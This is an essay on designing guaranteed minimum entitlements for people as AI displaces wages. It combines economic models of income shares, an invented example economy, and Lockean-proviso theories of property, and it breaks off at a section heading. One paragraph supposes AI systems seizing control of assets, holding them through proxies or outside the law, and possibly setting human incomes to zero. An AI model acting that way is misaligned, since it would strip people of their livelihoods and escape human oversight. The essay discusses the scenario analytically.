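# Defining baseline resource entitlements for humans in an economy run by AI

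## What a baseline entitlement is and why wages may stop providing one

A baseline entitlement, or floor, is a minimum claim on resources that a person is guaranteed without having to work or show need. It can be cash, goods such as housing and electricity, or ownership of something that yields an income. Universal basic income (UBI), a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone, is the best-known version, though no country has adopted it permanently. Interest in such guarantees has grown with the prospect that artificial intelligence (AI) will take over most paid work. Most adults live on their own wages, on the wages of someone in their household, or on pensions and benefits that depend heavily on wage taxes. If wages shrink to a small part of total income, what people receive will depend on what they own and what others owe them.

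Most existing welfare is not a floor in this sense. A means-tested benefit goes to people who prove that they are poor, and it shrinks or stops when their circumstances change, so their claim depends on the latest assessment. Some economists would attach a work condition even in a heavily automated economy. *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by Korinek and Lockwood, summarises an earlier result by Korinek and Juelfs that a work condition makes people better off only if work has benefits they don't take into account, such as adding to political stability or giving structure to their own days. Otherwise, people do best when they can choose whether to work and receive the same transfer either way.

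Charity differs from a baseline entitlement because the recipient cannot demand it. The same is true of "windfall clauses", voluntary promises by AI companies to share exceptional profits, as long as nobody can enforce them.

A floor is also compatible with very large inequality, because it sets a minimum for whoever has least and doesn't limit the gap between people, as an equality target would. If everyone receives an extra $20,000 a year, the dollar gap between the richest person and the poorest doesn't change. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) shows formally that adding the same sum to every income leaves the variance of incomes unchanged, so the effect on inequality depends on how the government raises the money.

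### Labour, capital and rent

Suppose a bakery earns $100,000 a year after paying for flour and power. The bakers get $60,000, the owner of the ovens and the building gets $35,000, and the owner of the land gets $5,000. The labour share is 60% and the capital share is 35%. The remaining 5% is rent, meaning income above what it takes to bring a resource into use. The landowner's income counts as rent because the land would be there even if nobody paid for it, unlike the ovens, which nobody would build without expecting a return.

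Part of the capital share can also be rent. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return to capital, which is the minimum investors require to make a particular investment, from anything they earn above it. If the oven owner would have invested for $25,000, the other $10,000 is rent, which the owner may earn because the town has no other bakery. In theory, taxing rent to fund a floor discourages nothing, while taxing the normal return discourages investment. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart because a high profit may be the reward for a risk that happened to pay off.

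If the owner installs a machine that does all the bakers' work, the bakery may earn more than before, but the $60,000 no longer goes to bakers. When this happens in one trade, workers can move to another. Whether it can happen in every trade at once depends on whether production still needs some human work.

### Where income goes as AI improves

Growiec and colleagues build a model of a whole economy around this question. They assume that output needs both physical action and instructions for it. A crane needs an operator, human or software, and an operator without a crane lifts nothing. In symbols,

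Y = F(K, G(H, AI)).

Here Y is output and K is physical capital, including the chips that run AI and the robots it operates. H is human cognitive work, and AI is the work of AI software. The function G combines human and AI work into a total cognitive input, S. The paper offers a standard functional form for each layer:

S = (βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω)^(1/ω)

Y = (αK^θ + (1 − α)S^θ)^(1/θ), with θ below zero.

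The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1, and the exponents θ and ω determine how easily one input can replace another. Because θ is negative, production always requires both hardware and cognitive input. If ω is negative, production also requires both human and AI work. If ω lies between 0 and 1, AI can do all the essential work without people.

If each input earns what it contributes, people's share of cognitive income is βH^ω divided by βH^ω + (1 − β)AI^ω. As AI work grows relative to human work, this share rises toward 100% if ω is negative and falls toward zero if ω is positive. For example, if β is one half and the amounts of human and AI work start out equal, people earn half of all cognitive income. If AI work then grows to 100 times the human amount, people's share rises to 99% when ω is −1 but falls to 9% when ω is 0.5. With ω still at 0.5, it falls to 1% by the time AI work is 10,000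 times the human amount.

As long as AI remains a tool, human attention is the scarce input, and people keep a stable share of income alongside the owners of hardware. Growiec and colleagues find the same outcome if AI can perform some essential tasks alone but not others. Workers move into the tasks that still need them, and pay there rises because those tasks limit total output. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, in which activities whose productivity lags absorb a growing share of spending. The owners of AI may do very well for a long time, but in the model their share of income eventually dwindles.

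The outcome reverses once no essential task needs a person. Human work is then a small addition to an enormous supply of substitutes, and its share of income tends to zero. AI companies may gain the most for a while, but software can spread almost instantly to whatever hardware exists. Hardware therefore runs short, and in the paper the share of income going to hardware owners tends to 100%. With α at one half and θ at −1, hardware earns half of all income when it and cognitive input are equally plentiful, and 90% when cognitive input is nine times as plentiful.

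The paper's result that hardware's share approaches 100% is less secure than its result that labour's share vanishes. The hardware result holds only if cognitive input keeps growing faster than hardware. But the paper assumes that the two grow at the same long-run rate, which most naturally means that they settle into a fixed ratio. In that case, the formula would keep hardware's share below 100%, and the rest would go to whoever owns the AI software. Labour's share would vanish either way, but the difference affects which assets are worth having a claim on as part of a baseline entitlement.

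Labour income could also be lost late in the process of automation, and the loss could be hard to see in pay statistics. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) counts a job as automated only when machines can do all of its core tasks. If each job has ten core tasks and tasks are automated independently, about two-thirds of jobs still need a person when machines can do 90% of tasks, and about one in ten still does when they can do 99%. Near full automation, total labour income and the number of jobs held by people shrink at the same rate in this model, so average pay in the remaining jobs can stay level while most people have no job.

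None of this would threaten anyone's livelihood if everyone owned a fair amount of hardware. Labour is spread widely because each person has one brain, but people can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to their heirs. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Because capital is so concentrated, they favour policies that spread its ownership or its proceeds.

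Those policies assume that people own the capital, but the paper also considers an economy in which they gradually stop owning it. AI systems might come to control the money their services earn, either because competing firms hand them the authority or because they seize it. They could hold assets through legal personhood, through human proxies or outside the law. If they respect human property, the human economy keeps growing alongside theirs but shrinks toward zero as a share of the total. Because nearly all the new wealth would belong to no person, inequality among people may even fall while they lose their claim on almost everything the economy produces, which is a good reason to judge a floor by its level. If AI systems stopped respecting human property, they could set human incomes wherever they liked, possibly at zero, and a legal entitlement would not help. Korinek and Lockwood describe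 a similar late stage, in which AI systems absorb resources for purposes other than human consumption, and they propose taxing AI-held capital directly at that point.

### AI and work in late 2026

AI capabilities are changing much faster than employment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills that matter for AI research and development, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. In the United States, the labour share, the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation, was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Much of that decline is old. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips,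 2026) gives a high of 66.2% in late 1960, and the economist Gregory Daco holds that the productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" to date, though he also saw signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors (Reuters, *Fed's Barr*, 2026).

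Some researchers doubt that the change will be quick or complete. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society but argue that the pace will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor made an early version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they classed AI with electricity and the internet. Demand for human work may also persist. Korinek and Lockwood allow that people may still want certain goods and services from other people, however capable machines become. New kinds of work could appear as well. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new human tasks and at about 60% if new tasks fully offset the old ones. The higher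 figure assumes that the new tasks are as productive as the ones machines took over.

In the terms of the Growiec model, the argument about demand assumes that some essential tasks will always need people, which may prove correct. The argument about institutions is more about how fast the transition happens than where it ends. A slow transition gives a country more time to build a floor, but doesn't show that it can do without one. A labour share of 40% or 60% doesn't protect everybody either, because it is a total for the whole economy, and a large number of people could still be unable to earn a wage with their skills.

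### An example economy

An invented economy of one million people lets us compare candidate floors numerically. All its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not forecasts. "Land" means all natural resources, including building sites, minerals and radio spectrum, as it does in economics. The floor basket is the goods and services that the floor should cover for one person for a year. In this economy, land prices rise to 20 times their starting level between year 0 and year 20, while all other prices fall by 90%.

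| Per person, in the money of each year | Year 0 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Income from labour | $60,000 (60%) | $50,000 (5%) |
| Income from capital | $35,000 (35%) | $850,000 (85%) |
| Income from land | $5,000 (5%) | $100,000 (10%) |
| Floor basket: land | $4,000 | $80,000 |
| Floor basket: everything else | $16,000 | $1,600 |
| Floor basket: total | $20,000 | $81,600 |

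Labour income per person falls by only a sixth over the 20 years, but it goes from covering the cost of the basket three times over in year 0 to covering about 61% of it in year 20. Manufactured goods become very cheap over that period, but housing does not.

Most of the shortfall comes from the land figures, which are also the easiest to dispute. Growiec and colleagues leave land out of their model, citing an estimate by Trammell and Patel that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that has stayed rather flat historically. If land prices only quadrupled, the year 20 basket would cost $17,600, less than at the start. Average labour income would cover that comfortably, but a person with no wage and no assets still couldn't afford it.

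### The decisions and the tests

Anyone designing a floor for an economy like this has to settle several questions, roughly in this order:

1. What must nobody fall below, and on what grounds? One candidate is the Lockean proviso, the condition that taking unowned resources is just only if the taker leaves "enough, and as good" for others.
2. How large is the claim, and does it come in dollars, in goods or as a fraction of output?
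3. What pays for it? The main candidates are the value of land and natural resources, a public wealth fund (a pool of state-owned assets whose returns pay for dividends or services), and universal basic capital, which gives each person income-earning assets in their own name.
4. How should statisticians measure the floor when some prices soar and others collapse?
5. What stops later governments, or powerful owners, from wearing it down?
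6. How much of the administration should go to an AI steward, an AI system that runs the scheme on people's behalf?
7. Do the answers work together as one scheme?

Whatever the answers, four tests apply to the resulting entitlement: whether it is enough, whether it keeps up as the economy changes, whether something backs it, and whether anyone can take it away.

A floor is enough if a person with no other income can buy the basket with it. In the example economy, average labour income would be enough to buy the basket in year 0 but not in year 20. Someone without a job earns no wages to buy it with in either year.

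An entitlement keeps pace if it remains sufficient as the economy changes, without a new political decision each time. A payment fixed at $20,000 buys the whole basket in year 0 and about a quarter of it in year 20. The usual remedy is indexation, which automatically adjusts the payment in line with prices, output or another measured quantity. The choice of quantity can matter as much as the starting amount.

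Backing is an identifiable asset or revenue large enough to cover the payments. In year 0, a tax that took a third of labour income could fund the basket if people kept working as before. By year 20, all the labour income in the country would not be enough. Korinek and Lockwood prove more generally that as the capital share approaches 100%, the most that labour taxes can raise falls towards zero as a share of output. A welfare state funded by payroll taxes therefore loses its revenue as its citizens lose their wages.

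The last test covers more than repeal by a legislature. An administrator can also withhold a payment, and a holder short of money can sell the claim to it unless the claim is inalienable, meaning it cannot be sold, pledged or given away. Wages have always had some informal protection, because employers and governments need people to work and people can refuse. In an economy that no longer needs their work, a baseline entitlement needs another source of protection.

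## Choosing what people must not fall below: readings of the Lockean proviso

A guarantee needs a justification, which affects its size. One possible justification is that people who own resources everyone was once free to use may owe something to those they now shut out. The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Second Treatise* of 1689, wrote that a person who works on an unowned thing comes to own it, "at least where there is enough, and as good left in common for others". This condition, the Lockean proviso, appeals to people who disagree about most other questions of redistribution, because it is a rule about acquiring property and doesn't rest on a duty to help the poor. But they disagree about what it means. In year 20 of the example economy, one reading supports a floor of about $1,000 a year and another supports $100,000.

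### What Locke wrote

Locke starts from the premises that God gave the earth to humankind in common and that each person owns his own body and labour. Someone who picks up acorns under an oak joins his labour to them and makes them his. He doesn't need everyone's consent, because he would starve while waiting for it. The proviso appears at this point, in section 27, and section 33 applies it to land. A man who fences a field harms nobody as long as others still have more good land than they can use, just as nobody loses when a man takes a long drink from a river. In section 31, Locke adds that people may take only as much as they can use before it spoils.

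The philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that section 27 states a separate condition. Layman (2015), in *Sufficiency and freedom in Locke's theory of property*, sets out his argument. "P, at least where Q" most naturally means that Q is sufficient for P. On that reading, a taking that leaves enough for others is certainly just, but one that leaves too little may also be just. Four paragraphs later, Locke asks how much anyone may take, as if for the first time, and answers with the rule against waste. A strict proviso would also clash with his view that people's first duty is to preserve themselves, since in a famine it could forbid them to eat. On Waldron's reading, Locke still protects the destitute, but through a right of charity, which lets people in desperate need use what others own.

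Layman finds these arguments compelling but reports that they have persuaded few others. Locke contrasts an early age of plenty, when nobody had reason to complain about other people's holdings, with later scarcity, when some people suffered "prejudice" and "injury". Locke would also have had little reason to mention what remains for others if it didn't matter. Layman's own solution is that Locke wanted property to serve both people's material survival and their independence from anyone's arbitrary power. Large holdings can improve the first while damaging the second. *Quality Check*, which draws on Locke's writings on vine-growing and interest rates, concludes that "as good" comes closest to meaning good enough to survive on.

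We therefore can't determine from Locke's text what a floor should be. A right of charity wouldn't provide a floor anyway, because only people in desperate need can use it. Anyone who bases an entitlement on the proviso has to defend that entitlement on its merits.

### From a limit on taking to a claim on income

Even on the traditional reading, the proviso only tells takers when to stop. If someone ignores it, the direct consequence is that the thing stays open to everyone, and not that anybody receives an income. Getting from the limit to an income takes a further argument:

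1. While nobody owns a resource, everyone is free to use it.
2. An owner gains a right to exclude, which ends that freedom for everyone else without their agreement.
3. Ending it is just only if each of them ends up no worse off than some baseline. This is the proviso.
4. An owner who would otherwise fail this condition can keep the property by making up the difference.
5. Where owners can't realistically hand the resource back, because cities and mines now stand on it, payment is the only way left to meet the condition. The people they exclude then have a claim to be paid.
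6. Nobody can work out which of millions of holdings pushed which person below the baseline. Owners should therefore pay into a common fund, and the fund should pay people directly.

Schmidtz, in *The Institution of Property*, explains that ownership needs this kind of justification because owning land cancels other people's freedom to use it. If I were merely at liberty to plant a garden there, my neighbours might be at liberty to interfere with it. The step about making up the difference comes from Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which made the proviso central to modern libertarian thought. Nozick allows an otherwise wrongful appropriation if the taker compensates the others so that their situation does not get worse.

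Some libertarians reject the third step. Vallentyne (2007), in *On Original Appropriation*, describes a radical right-libertarian view on which people who take unowned resources owe nothing to anyone, because those resources came without conditions. But if nobody owned the resources, the taker had no special claim to them either, so the lack of an owner doesn't explain why everyone else should now have to keep out.

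The argument also doesn't justify paying everyone. The French socialist Charles Fourier held that civilisation had deprived people of the freedom to gather, pasture and hunt, and that they were owed a guaranteed minimum in return. Nozick replied that this was too strong, because only people whom civilisation had left worse off overall could claim compensation. If Nozick is right, claimants would have to prove a loss, much as welfare applicants have to prove need. A universal floor follows only if everyone has a share in the resources to begin with, or if it is so hard to identify who has lost that paying everyone is the better way to ensure those people are compensated.

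### Nozick's baseline

Nozick separates two ways in which taking something can leave other people worse off. They lose the chance to take it themselves, and they lose the free use of it. If the lost chance counts, no permanent property can be just. The last person to claim land wrongs the next arrival by leaving none to claim. The claimant before her then wronged her by leaving no land she could rightfully claim, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier claim, back to the first. Nozick avoids this result by counting only the loss of free use, which other benefits can offset.

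In Nozick's best-known case, nobody may claim the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. The same limit applies to a man who owned one waterhole among many if all the others dry up through no fault of his. The owner of the only island in an area also may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea.

Whether someone is worse off under the proviso depends on the comparison, which Nozick admits he hasn't settled. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* distinguishes two interpretations, which compare a person's life either with a world in which that particular holding had stayed unowned or with a world that had no ownership at all. The paper defends the second, partly with an example in which two loggers earn a good living until a third person claims a forest and the price of wood drops. The loggers would be better off if that forest had stayed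 unclaimed, yet it would be odd to say that the newcomer owes them compensation, and Nozick himself excludes losses from competition.

Because of that exclusion, the proviso gives a translator no complaint about income she loses to an AI system, which counts as a competitor. She can complain only if she has fallen below the life she could have led in a world without ownership. Nozick thinks this standard is very low and that a free market won't in fact breach it.

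### Schmidtz on what latecomers gain

Nozick's confidence rests mainly on the claim that appropriation can increase what is available to others. Locke estimated that ten enclosed acres yield as much as a hundred wild ones, so whoever encloses ten "may truly be said, to give ninety acres to Mankind". Schmidtz extends the point to everyone who arrives after the land has gone, since they can buy many more goods than the first arrivals could. The settlers of Jamestown arrived early, in 1607, but their lives were far shorter and harder than those of poor Americans today.

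Leaving things unowned can also destroy them. Schmidtz describes fishers in the Philippines and Tonga who dumped bleach into coral reefs. The bleach suffocated the fish, which then floated to the surface, but it also killed the coral. A fisher who held back would not have saved the reef for his children, because another fisher would have destroyed it. By contrast, a turtle farm in the Cayman Islands raised the survival rate of hatchlings from as little as 0.1% in the wild to well over 50%. Schmidtz answers the objection that a taking fails to leave enough and as good by asking "compared to what?" He argues that once a resource is scarce, the proviso can require people to take control of it.

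This is strong evidence that controlled access usually works better than unrestricted access. Schmidtz acknowledges that groups and governments can restrict access too, so the evidence doesn't favour private owners in particular. It also doesn't show that every individual gains. Spafford (2023), in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, gives the example of a fishpond. Ownership may prevent overfishing and so benefit nearly everyone, but a person who only wants fish this month is worse off. Under Spafford's version of the proviso, which compares that person's position with a world where the owner never existed, this one loss is enough to block the ownership claim. The proviso also rules out any claim that would let an owner waive the rules that help others while keeping those that hurt them. Practically nobody would then own natural resources, and an egalitarian principle would govern how people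 may use them.

The standard is too strict to be useful for a floor, because a single unusual preference could void a title that benefits everybody else. But Spafford is right that average gains are not enough. Nozick's own test also applies to each person separately, and the gains that Schmidtz describes reached most latecomers through trade, because they had labour to sell. By year 20 of the example economy, a person with no assets whose labour nobody wants has nothing to trade for the goods that ownership made possible, and no free land to live on. Without a transfer, her income is zero, which is below even a forager's living, so she has a claim under Nozick's proviso.

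Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, expects Nozick to answer that people whose labour is worthless would also have died in a world without private property. That may be true of someone too ill to gather food, but a healthy adult whom machines have outcompeted could have gathered enough to live.

### Cohen's objection

Cohen agrees that the crucial question is whether a taking leaves others worse off, but he objects that Nozick compares the taking with only one alternative, in which the resource stays open to everyone. Cohen imagines two people, A and B, who live off the same unowned land. He uses letters for their harvests, but invented numbers make the argument easier to follow.

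| Who controls the land | A's bushels of wheat | B's bushels of wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and both use it | 10 | 10 |
| A, who hires B | 15 | 11 |
| B, who hires A and organises the work equally well | 11 | 15 |
| B, who hires A and organises the work better | 16 | 18 |
| A and B jointly, splitting the gain equally | 13 | 13 |

Nozick's proviso allows A to take all the land, because B then gets 11 bushels instead of 10. But B could have taken the land first, and perhaps held back out of consideration for A. A's only advantage is having moved first. If B is the better organiser, the proviso protects an arrangement that leaves both of them with less than they could have had. A may not even have contributed anything, since B might design the whole division of labour and still receive 11 bushels, because A owns the land and B would otherwise starve.

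Joint ownership changes B's position most. When land is open to all, anyone may use it without asking, and Nozick assumes that anyone may also claim it. If A and B own it jointly, neither can fence it off without the other's agreement, so B can turn down 11 bushels and bargain for more. Cohen complains that Nozick treats the world as open to claim without arguing for this or even noticing that he needs to.

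Defenders of Nozick have some good replies. Nozick points out that believers in collective property also need to explain how it began, and why people living in a territory have rights to its minerals that outsiders lack. Cohen doesn't prove that the world started out jointly owned. He also acknowledges a problem with joint ownership. If I need the community's permission to use any part of the world, I can do almost nothing on my own, and my ownership of myself is empty. He answers that a worker without property is no better off, because he can't use any equipment without an employer's permission. This answer is stronger once employers no longer need the worker.

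Cohen's objection works against the idea that Nozick's baseline is the only natural one, but it doesn't establish a replacement. Cohen also argues that if every reasonable alternative counts, no economic system can pass, including socialism, because someone would always have done better under a different one. He would therefore abandon Lockean tests of whole systems. He considers the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle more workable. It compares the worst-off position under one system with the worst-off position under others, whoever occupies it. A floor can meet that kind of standard by guaranteeing a level to anyone with no other income, though it can't guarantee each individual the best life they might have had under some other system.

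### Equal shares of natural resources

Left-libertarians accept that people own themselves but hold that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. In *Capitalism, justice and equal starts*, Steiner (1987) argues that a principle of equal liberty gives each person a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Because the share is of value rather than acreage, a person can keep a valuable site by paying for it. *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* states the corresponding duty of people who appropriate resources to compensate anyone left with less than their share. This makes it much easier than it is for Nozick to get from a limit on appropriation to an income, because nobody has to prove that they are worse off than they would be in a world without property.

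Locke's condition is stricter than equal division. As Cohen notes, Locke's takers leave others as much as they had before, not merely as much as the takers took. Suppose five people find five equally good fields. Under a rule of equal shares, each can take one. Under Locke's rule, unless the others already had more land than they could use, even the first person can't take a field, because that would leave fewer for the rest. Equal shares are therefore a substitute for Locke's condition that still works when land is scarce.

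Eric Mack, a libertarian critic of Steiner, denies in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Libertarianism and Land, Rights Theory* (2012) that anyone has a natural and equal right to raw materials. Narveson argues in *Libertarianism vs. Marxism* (1998) that resources aren't really natural, because all of them require work before they are useful. Cohen insists in *Once more into the breach of self-ownership* (1998) that natural resources still matter. The bakery from the previous section gives a reason to side with Cohen. The landowner collects $5,000 after the bakers and the owner of the ovens have taken their shares, so someone will pay for the bare site even when all the useful work is paid for separately. Narveson's point explains why the resource share may be small. Locke put labour's contribution to the value of useful things at nine-tenths or even 99 parts in 100.

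The argument for equal shares also extends across borders. *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* would have countries pay into a global fund for the unimproved natural resources they have appropriated. The example economy has no neighbours, so this question doesn't arise there, but a real country with valuable land might owe some of its dividend to people elsewhere. Measuring equal shares is also a problem. Brown, in *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, treats an equal share of money value as a practical rule for carrying out a more abstract ideal of equality. Money value depends on what bidders will pay, and in an automated economy the highest bidders for a site may want it for data centres.

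In *Self-Ownership and Equality* (2003), the philosopher Michael Otsuka interprets the proviso as requiring equally advantageous shares, meaning shares that give everyone equal opportunity for welfare. The shares need not be equal in price, since people who need more resources to have the same chance of a good life would receive more.

Suppose that 100,000 of the million people in the example economy have disabilities that cost them $20,000 a year, and that people are otherwise alike. Land income in year 0 is $5 billion, which would be exactly enough to give $23,000 to each person with a disability and $3,000 to everyone else. In year 20, if land income is $100 billion and the extra costs are the same, the payments would be $118,000 and $98,000. The $20,000 difference stays the same but becomes small relative to the payments.

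Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality* (2003) objects that Otsuka's standard requires would-be owners to know too much about everyone else's prospects, whereas an absolute standard would let them use and trade things without that knowledge. A tax-funded payment would relieve individual owners of this burden, but whoever runs the scheme would still have to assess each person's needs and abilities. A floor that people are entitled to without showing need can include Otsuka's reading only as a common minimum with supplements on top.

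### Enough to live on, and power to act

A sufficiency reading bases the proviso on the purpose of property. In *Libertarian property rights and the Lockean sufficiency proviso*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the philosopher Fabian Wendt argues that private property is justified because it lets people pursue projects, almost all of which require resources they can count on. A person with too little can't pursue projects at all, so this justification holds only if the system gives everyone enough.

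Wendt applies the condition to the whole practice of property, not to each act of taking. It therefore doesn't matter whether any unclaimed land remains, as long as people can acquire enough through trade, gifts or other means. A guaranteed basic income is one way to satisfy the condition, though he allows that an economy without a welfare state might also satisfy it. Society need not bring everyone up to the threshold if doing so would defeat the purpose of having property. This exception would matter in a poor economy, but it is hard to see how it could excuse a shortfall in year 20, when the basket costs about 8% of average income.

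*Why the Sufficiency Proviso Is Not Enough* (2024) objects that concern for people's projects leads to equal shares and gives no reason to stop at enough. *The Tenuous Foundations of the Sufficiency Proviso*, published in a libertarian journal, concludes that the argument for the proviso fails as it stands. The weakest step seems to be from caring about people's projects to requiring others to support them. In *The Project Pursuit Argument for Self-Ownership and Private Property* (2022), Wendt treats property as a convention that is justifiable only if it meets the sufficiency threshold. This helps the argument, because a person who gets nothing from a convention has little reason to respect it. But it leaves "enough" undefined, and pursuing projects probably takes more than the means to survive.

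Mack (2002) responds to Cohen with an alternative that keeps closer to self-ownership, a "new and improved Lockean proviso." On this view, owning yourself includes being able to use your powers in the world, so other people may not use their property in ways that severely disable those powers. If you owned all the land around someone's house and refused to let her out, you would violate the proviso even if you never touched her. Palomino Flores (2020) replies that collective property could also satisfy this condition, in which case the proviso doesn't refute Cohen.

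The difficulty with Mack's version in an AI economy is that losing a market is different from losing a power. A carpenter can still make a table when nobody will pay for it. Owners disable her only if she has no wood, tools or place to work. Mack's proviso most clearly supports access to land and materials, which could be provided as cash but need not be.

### The readings in the example economy

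Nobody knows what an average person would live on in a world without ownership, so $1,000 a year serves as a stand-in. An equal land share is land income divided by the population. The sufficiency reading uses the floor basket as its threshold.

| Reading | Year 0 | Year 20 | Share of the basket it buys, year 0 and year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick: no worse off than without ownership | $1,000 | $1,000 | 5%, then 1% |
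| Steiner: equal share of natural resource value | $5,000 | $100,000 | 25%, then 123% |
| Otsuka: equal opportunity for welfare | $5,000 on average, more for greater needs | $100,000 on average, more for greater needs | Varies by person |
| Wendt: enough to pursue projects | $20,000 | $81,600 | 100% in both years |
| Mack: no disabling of people's powers | Access to land and materials | Access to land and materials | No fixed amount |

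Income per person rises tenfold over the 20 years, but Nozick's floor does not change, so it falls from 1% of average income to 0.1%. Nothing in the actual economy can raise it, because the baseline is a world that never had this economy. *The demandingness of Nozick's 'Lockean' proviso* notes that a world without ownership might still progress, though extremely slowly. If it improved by 1% a year, the floor would reach about $1,220 by year 20. Converting a forager's living into dollars is guesswork, and prices change over the period, but a different conversion would not improve the living itself.

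Nozick suggests measuring the importance of original appropriation by the share of income that comes from land and raw materials. In the example economy, that share rises from 5% to 10%. By that measure, original appropriation matters more in year 20, but the compensation he would require stays the same.

Steiner's equal share covers only a quarter of the basket in year 0, so it would not protect a person with no wage, but it exceeds the basket in year 20. This result doesn't depend heavily on land prices rising 20 times. If other prices fall 90% and land income moves in line with land prices, the share covers the basket once land prices reach 1.6 times their starting level, when the share and the basket are both $8,000. The share can catch up because the basket contains $4,000 of land at year 0 prices, less than the average share of $5,000. If a decent life required more land than the average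 person's share, no rise in land prices would close the gap.

Only the sufficiency reading passes the first of the four tests, whether the floor is enough, in both years. It passes by definition, because its threshold is the basket. But Wendt's argument does not identify an asset or a revenue that should pay for it. Steiner's reading identifies land rent but guarantees no particular standard of living. A floor can use sufficiency to set the minimum and an equal claim on natural resources as one source of the money. The two don't have to come from the same theory, because a person can have a right to a share of land rent and a separate claim to be able to live.

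### Once or continuously

A floor has to last, so it matters whether owners must satisfy the proviso only when they acquire something or keep satisfying it afterward. Checking it only at acquisition would give owners certainty, but acquisitions that were harmless at the time can become harmful in combination or when circumstances change.

Even Nozick supports a continuing duty. He writes that every title carries the "historical shadow" of the proviso. If it would be wrong to claim all the drinkable water in the world, it is also wrong to claim some and buy the rest. Similarly, the owner of a desert waterhole may have done nothing wrong in acquiring it, but if all the others dry up, he faces a limit on what he may charge. Nozick argues that this limit is part of the right of property, not an emergency exception to it.

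Wendt's version also applies continuously, because a practice that gave everyone enough last year may fail to do so this year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* adds that private property is "continually in need of public justification" because the public pays for the force that upholds it. An owner who calls the police 20 years after acquiring property is still relying on other people's cooperation.

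Steiner suggests that the equal share could be paid once, when a person reaches adulthood. If the payment in year 0 were 20 times that year's land income per person, a new adult would receive $100,000. By year 20, a single year's share would be worth that much. A valuer who foresaw the rise in rents would have set the payment higher, but nobody can forecast rents well during a technological upheaval. A young person can also spend a single payment long before needing it. Yearly payments avoid both problems.

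A continuing duty must also cover newcomers. Schmidtz reports that most theorists count future generations among the "others" for whom takers must leave enough and as good. Someone born in year 15 never had a chance to claim land and never agreed to anyone else's claim.

### Models, chips and other produced things

In year 20, land provides $100,000 of income per person and capital provides $850,000. An equal share is therefore $100,000 if the proviso covers only natural resources, but $950,000 if it also covers everything that people and machines have produced, including AI models, chips and robots.

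Nozick never discusses AI, but his medical cases are similar. In one, a researcher makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can easily get, and sells it only on his own terms. People may die without it, yet he hasn't taken anything they would otherwise have had. A company that builds an AI model from plentiful ingredients is in much the same position. Cohen observes that a stricter proviso could treat the researcher differently, by letting people keep only what nobody else would want even in its finished form. But inventors could then keep almost nothing useful that they made, and it is hard to see why anyone would invent.

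Nozick also considers a person who finds a useful substance in a remote place and takes the whole supply. At first this deprives nobody, because no one else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, so the finder's right may weaken. Nozick uses the same reasoning to justify a time limit on patents. If several laboratories would have developed a similar AI model within months, exclusive rights over it should be short. Shorter rights would reduce the profits from exclusivity, which are a form of rent, but they wouldn't give anyone a share of a data centre.

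The natural inputs are a surer basis for a claim. Cohen quotes Steiner's argument that since nobody can make an object from nothing, every title to a manufactured thing derives from titles to natural things. A chip contains minerals, and the data centre that houses it occupies a site and uses power and often water. If those inputs are scarce, the people excluded from them have the same claim as they would against a farmer. The claim is to the value of the inputs, not the whole value of the chip. In the example economy, the $100,000 of land income already includes the value of these inputs.

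Whether owners deserve all the rest is less clear when little human effort goes into production. Locke credited a man with the turf that his servant had cut, and an owner could claim an AI system's output on the same grounds. Nozick wonders in passing whether people who made things without effort, like cartoon characters who trail flowers behind them as they walk, would have a weaker claim to what they made. Cohen argues that the strongest defence of unequal wealth is that people have a right to the fruits of their own labour, so inequality becomes harder to defend as labour accounts for less of the value of goods. With labour's share at 5%, that defence covers little of the income in year 20. Cohen's point weakens the case for leaving capital income with the owners, but it doesn't show that everyone has a Lockean claim to it. Someone still had to save and take risks to build the machines,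 and a public claim on their returns needs a separate justification, such as public investment in them or the need to fund a sufficient floor.

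## Setting the size and unit of the floor

Someone has to state a floor as an amount of something before anyone can provide it, whether the floor is based on people's needs or on their share of natural resources. The amount can be a sum of money, a list of goods and services, a set of physical quantities such as energy and floor space, or a share of a total such as national income. In the example economy, $20,000, one floor basket and 20% of average income are worth the same in year 0 but differ widely in value by year 20.

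| Floor | Value in year 0 | Value in year 20 | Share of average income, year 20 | Share of the basket it buys, year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | $20,000 | $20,000 | 2% | 25% |
| Floor basket | $20,000 | $81,600 | 8% | 100% |
| 20% of average income | $20,000 | $200,000 | 20% | 245% |

### Who bears the risk of change

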